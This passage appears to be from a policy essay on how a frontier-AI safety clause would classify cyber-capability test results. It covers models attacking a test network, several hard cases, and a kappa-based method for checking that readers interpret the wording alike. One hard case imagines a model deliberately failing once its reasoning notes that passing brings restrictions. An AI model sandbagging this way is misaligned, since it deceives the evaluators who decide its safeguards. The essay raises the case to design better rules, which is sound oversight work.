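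Leaving out active defenders also makes the threshold easier for a model to reach. Testers could hire a team to defend the network, but a model's result would then depend on how good the team was that week. Attackers can also choose victims that have no such team. The clause at least states that defenders are excluded, so nobody can raise their absence as an objection after a test.

For the fallback, the security firm Irregular has already tested two of the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If Astra counts as a pass on Zero Energy and Sol as a failure, the passing score would be (86 + 34) / 2 = 60. Two models are limited evidence for setting a passing score, so AISI should add others while it can still run both tests. The clause has AISI run the suite because Irregular did its evaluation with OpenAI.

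### The clause applied to Zero Energy

GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the objective in all twelve runs, and one success is enough. Paragraph 4 calls for a version of the model that refuses as little as possible, and paragraph 2 provides for an undefended network. But the models started with more access than paragraph 2 allows, so AISI would have to find "not ruled out" unless it could show from the logs that the extra access made no difference.

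The developer must have the same safeguards in place under either finding, so the doubt affects only whether it also stops training. This caution may look timid after a perfect score, but AISI could soon resolve the doubt. It could correct the error and repeat the twelve runs for about $2,000 at the median cost, and one success would be enough. AISI could also rely on paragraph 8 and combine the result with OpenAI's own evidence from September.

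Without the phrase "built as AISI designed it", paragraph 2 would name only Zero Energy. The developer could then say that this meant the network AISI intended, and a critic could say that it meant the network AISI built, including the error.

GPT-6 Astra's unfinished twelfth run makes no difference, because eleven others succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's test was faulty, but the model's failure is still informative because the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. However, AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Under the clause, AISI would need to complete thirty runs and then decide whether the model was still making progress when the runs ended.

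Paragraph 6 would also change the timing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Under the rewritten trigger, OpenAI would have handed over the final version at least thirty days before release, and the public would have seen the finding before the release.

### Three hard cases

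Suppose a model fails all thirty runs of the network test and every run of the software test. In four runs, its written reasoning includes the remark that a model which passes will face restrictions, and it then abandons a promising lead. Paragraph 5 counts this as a sign that the model held back, so the finding is "not ruled out". OpenAI's framework recommends a similar response to deliberate underperformance, using either a better test or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The case is harder if the model's reasoning includes only a remark that it seems to be in a test, and it then fails in the ordinary way. Two careful readers could disagree about whether that remark is a sign that the model held back.

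In another case, a developer's model fails alone but passes when AISI connects it to a rival company's model, which also fails alone. Paragraph 4 allows the rival's model as a tool, so the finding is "met". An attacker could buy access to both models, so the combined result matters even if the developer objects to having to act because of another company's work. A month later, the rival releases an improved version that passes by itself and is no longer allowed as a tool. The clause doesn't specify whether the first developer's finding lapses. Adding one sentence would fix this: "A finding stands until AISI replaces it."

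In the last case, a model fails both tests but, in an authorised exercise, gets into nine out of ten companies by talking to their employees. Paragraph 8, the backstop, applies if the model could cause severe harm, which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AISI would have to estimate what such a model could do to hospitals or banks, and an honest panel could decide either way. If the likely damage were $50 billion, the condition would not be met, although most people would want some precaution. OpenAI might still treat the model as High, but the clause cannot settle where Critical should begin.

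Other phrases are still open to dispute. People could argue about how hard AISI looked for "the best tools it can obtain", and AISI's choice of ten programs could make the software test easier or harder. The clause has AISI decide both points. It also doesn't define "safeguards at the Critical standard".

### Testing a draft on independent readers

The three cases were invented to find faults, and one exposed a fault. A developer can test a clause this way systematically before adopting it, by giving the draft and a set of case files to people who did not help write the clause. Each file describes a model, its test results and anything that went wrong. The readers work alone and answer the same question about each file, such as whether the developer must have its Critical safeguards in place before release. They also note which words they based their answer on.

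Some files can come from older models with known results, but most should describe borderline cases, because people learn little from easy ones. A critic of the company should write about half of the files. Otherwise they will cover only situations the drafters had already thought of.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of files on which two readers give the same answer. This can mislead, because readers who guess will also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

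κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These invented results are for two readers who judge the same fifty files, first under the current wording and then under the new clause.

| Must the safeguards be in place? | Current wording | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say yes | 14 | 21 |
| Only reader A says yes | 10 | 2 |
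| Only reader B says yes | 6 | 1 |
| Both readers say no | 20 | 26 |

Under the current wording, the readers agree on 14 + 20 = 34 files, or 68%. Reader A says yes to 24 files (48%) and reader B to 20 (40%). If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of the time and no 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, so chance agreement is 50.4%. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.35.

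Under the new clause, the two readers agree on 47 of the 50 files, or 94%. Chance agreement is about 50.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.88. This figure is rough because there are only fifty files, and its 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 1. The interval for the current wording would be about 0.09 to 0.62, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. A fair comparison also needs a different but similar pair of readers for each wording, because people who have already judged the files will remember them.

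The mix of files also matters, because a draft tested mostly on harmless models would look clearer than it is. Suppose that, of 50 files, both readers say no to 46 and each says yes to two on which the other says no. They agree 92% of the time, but they have never agreed that a model met the condition. Chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The files that readers disagree on are more useful to the drafter than the score. If the readers cite the same word in their notes, that word needs a definition. If they read the clause the same way but drew different conclusions from an unclear test log, the rule for uncertainty needs work instead.

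Readers in a trial have nothing at stake, so some of them should argue as the developer's lawyer or its fiercest critic would. If they can make serious cases for opposite answers, the wording is more open to dispute than the kappa indicates.

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the threshold is in the right place, because kappa measures only whether people read the text the same way. Readers would agree just as well on a clause requiring thirty successes in thirty runs as on one requiring a single success. They would also agree perfectly on an irrelevant criterion, such as whether a model's name begins with G. The right threshold depends on what models on either side of it can do.

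The real results offer a small check on that. The network test separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, from two models that OpenAI rated Critical. But OpenAI assigned those ratings itself, and three models are a very small sample. In July, OpenAI models that had no Critical rating broke into Hugging Face, so a line that starts at Critical may already be too high.
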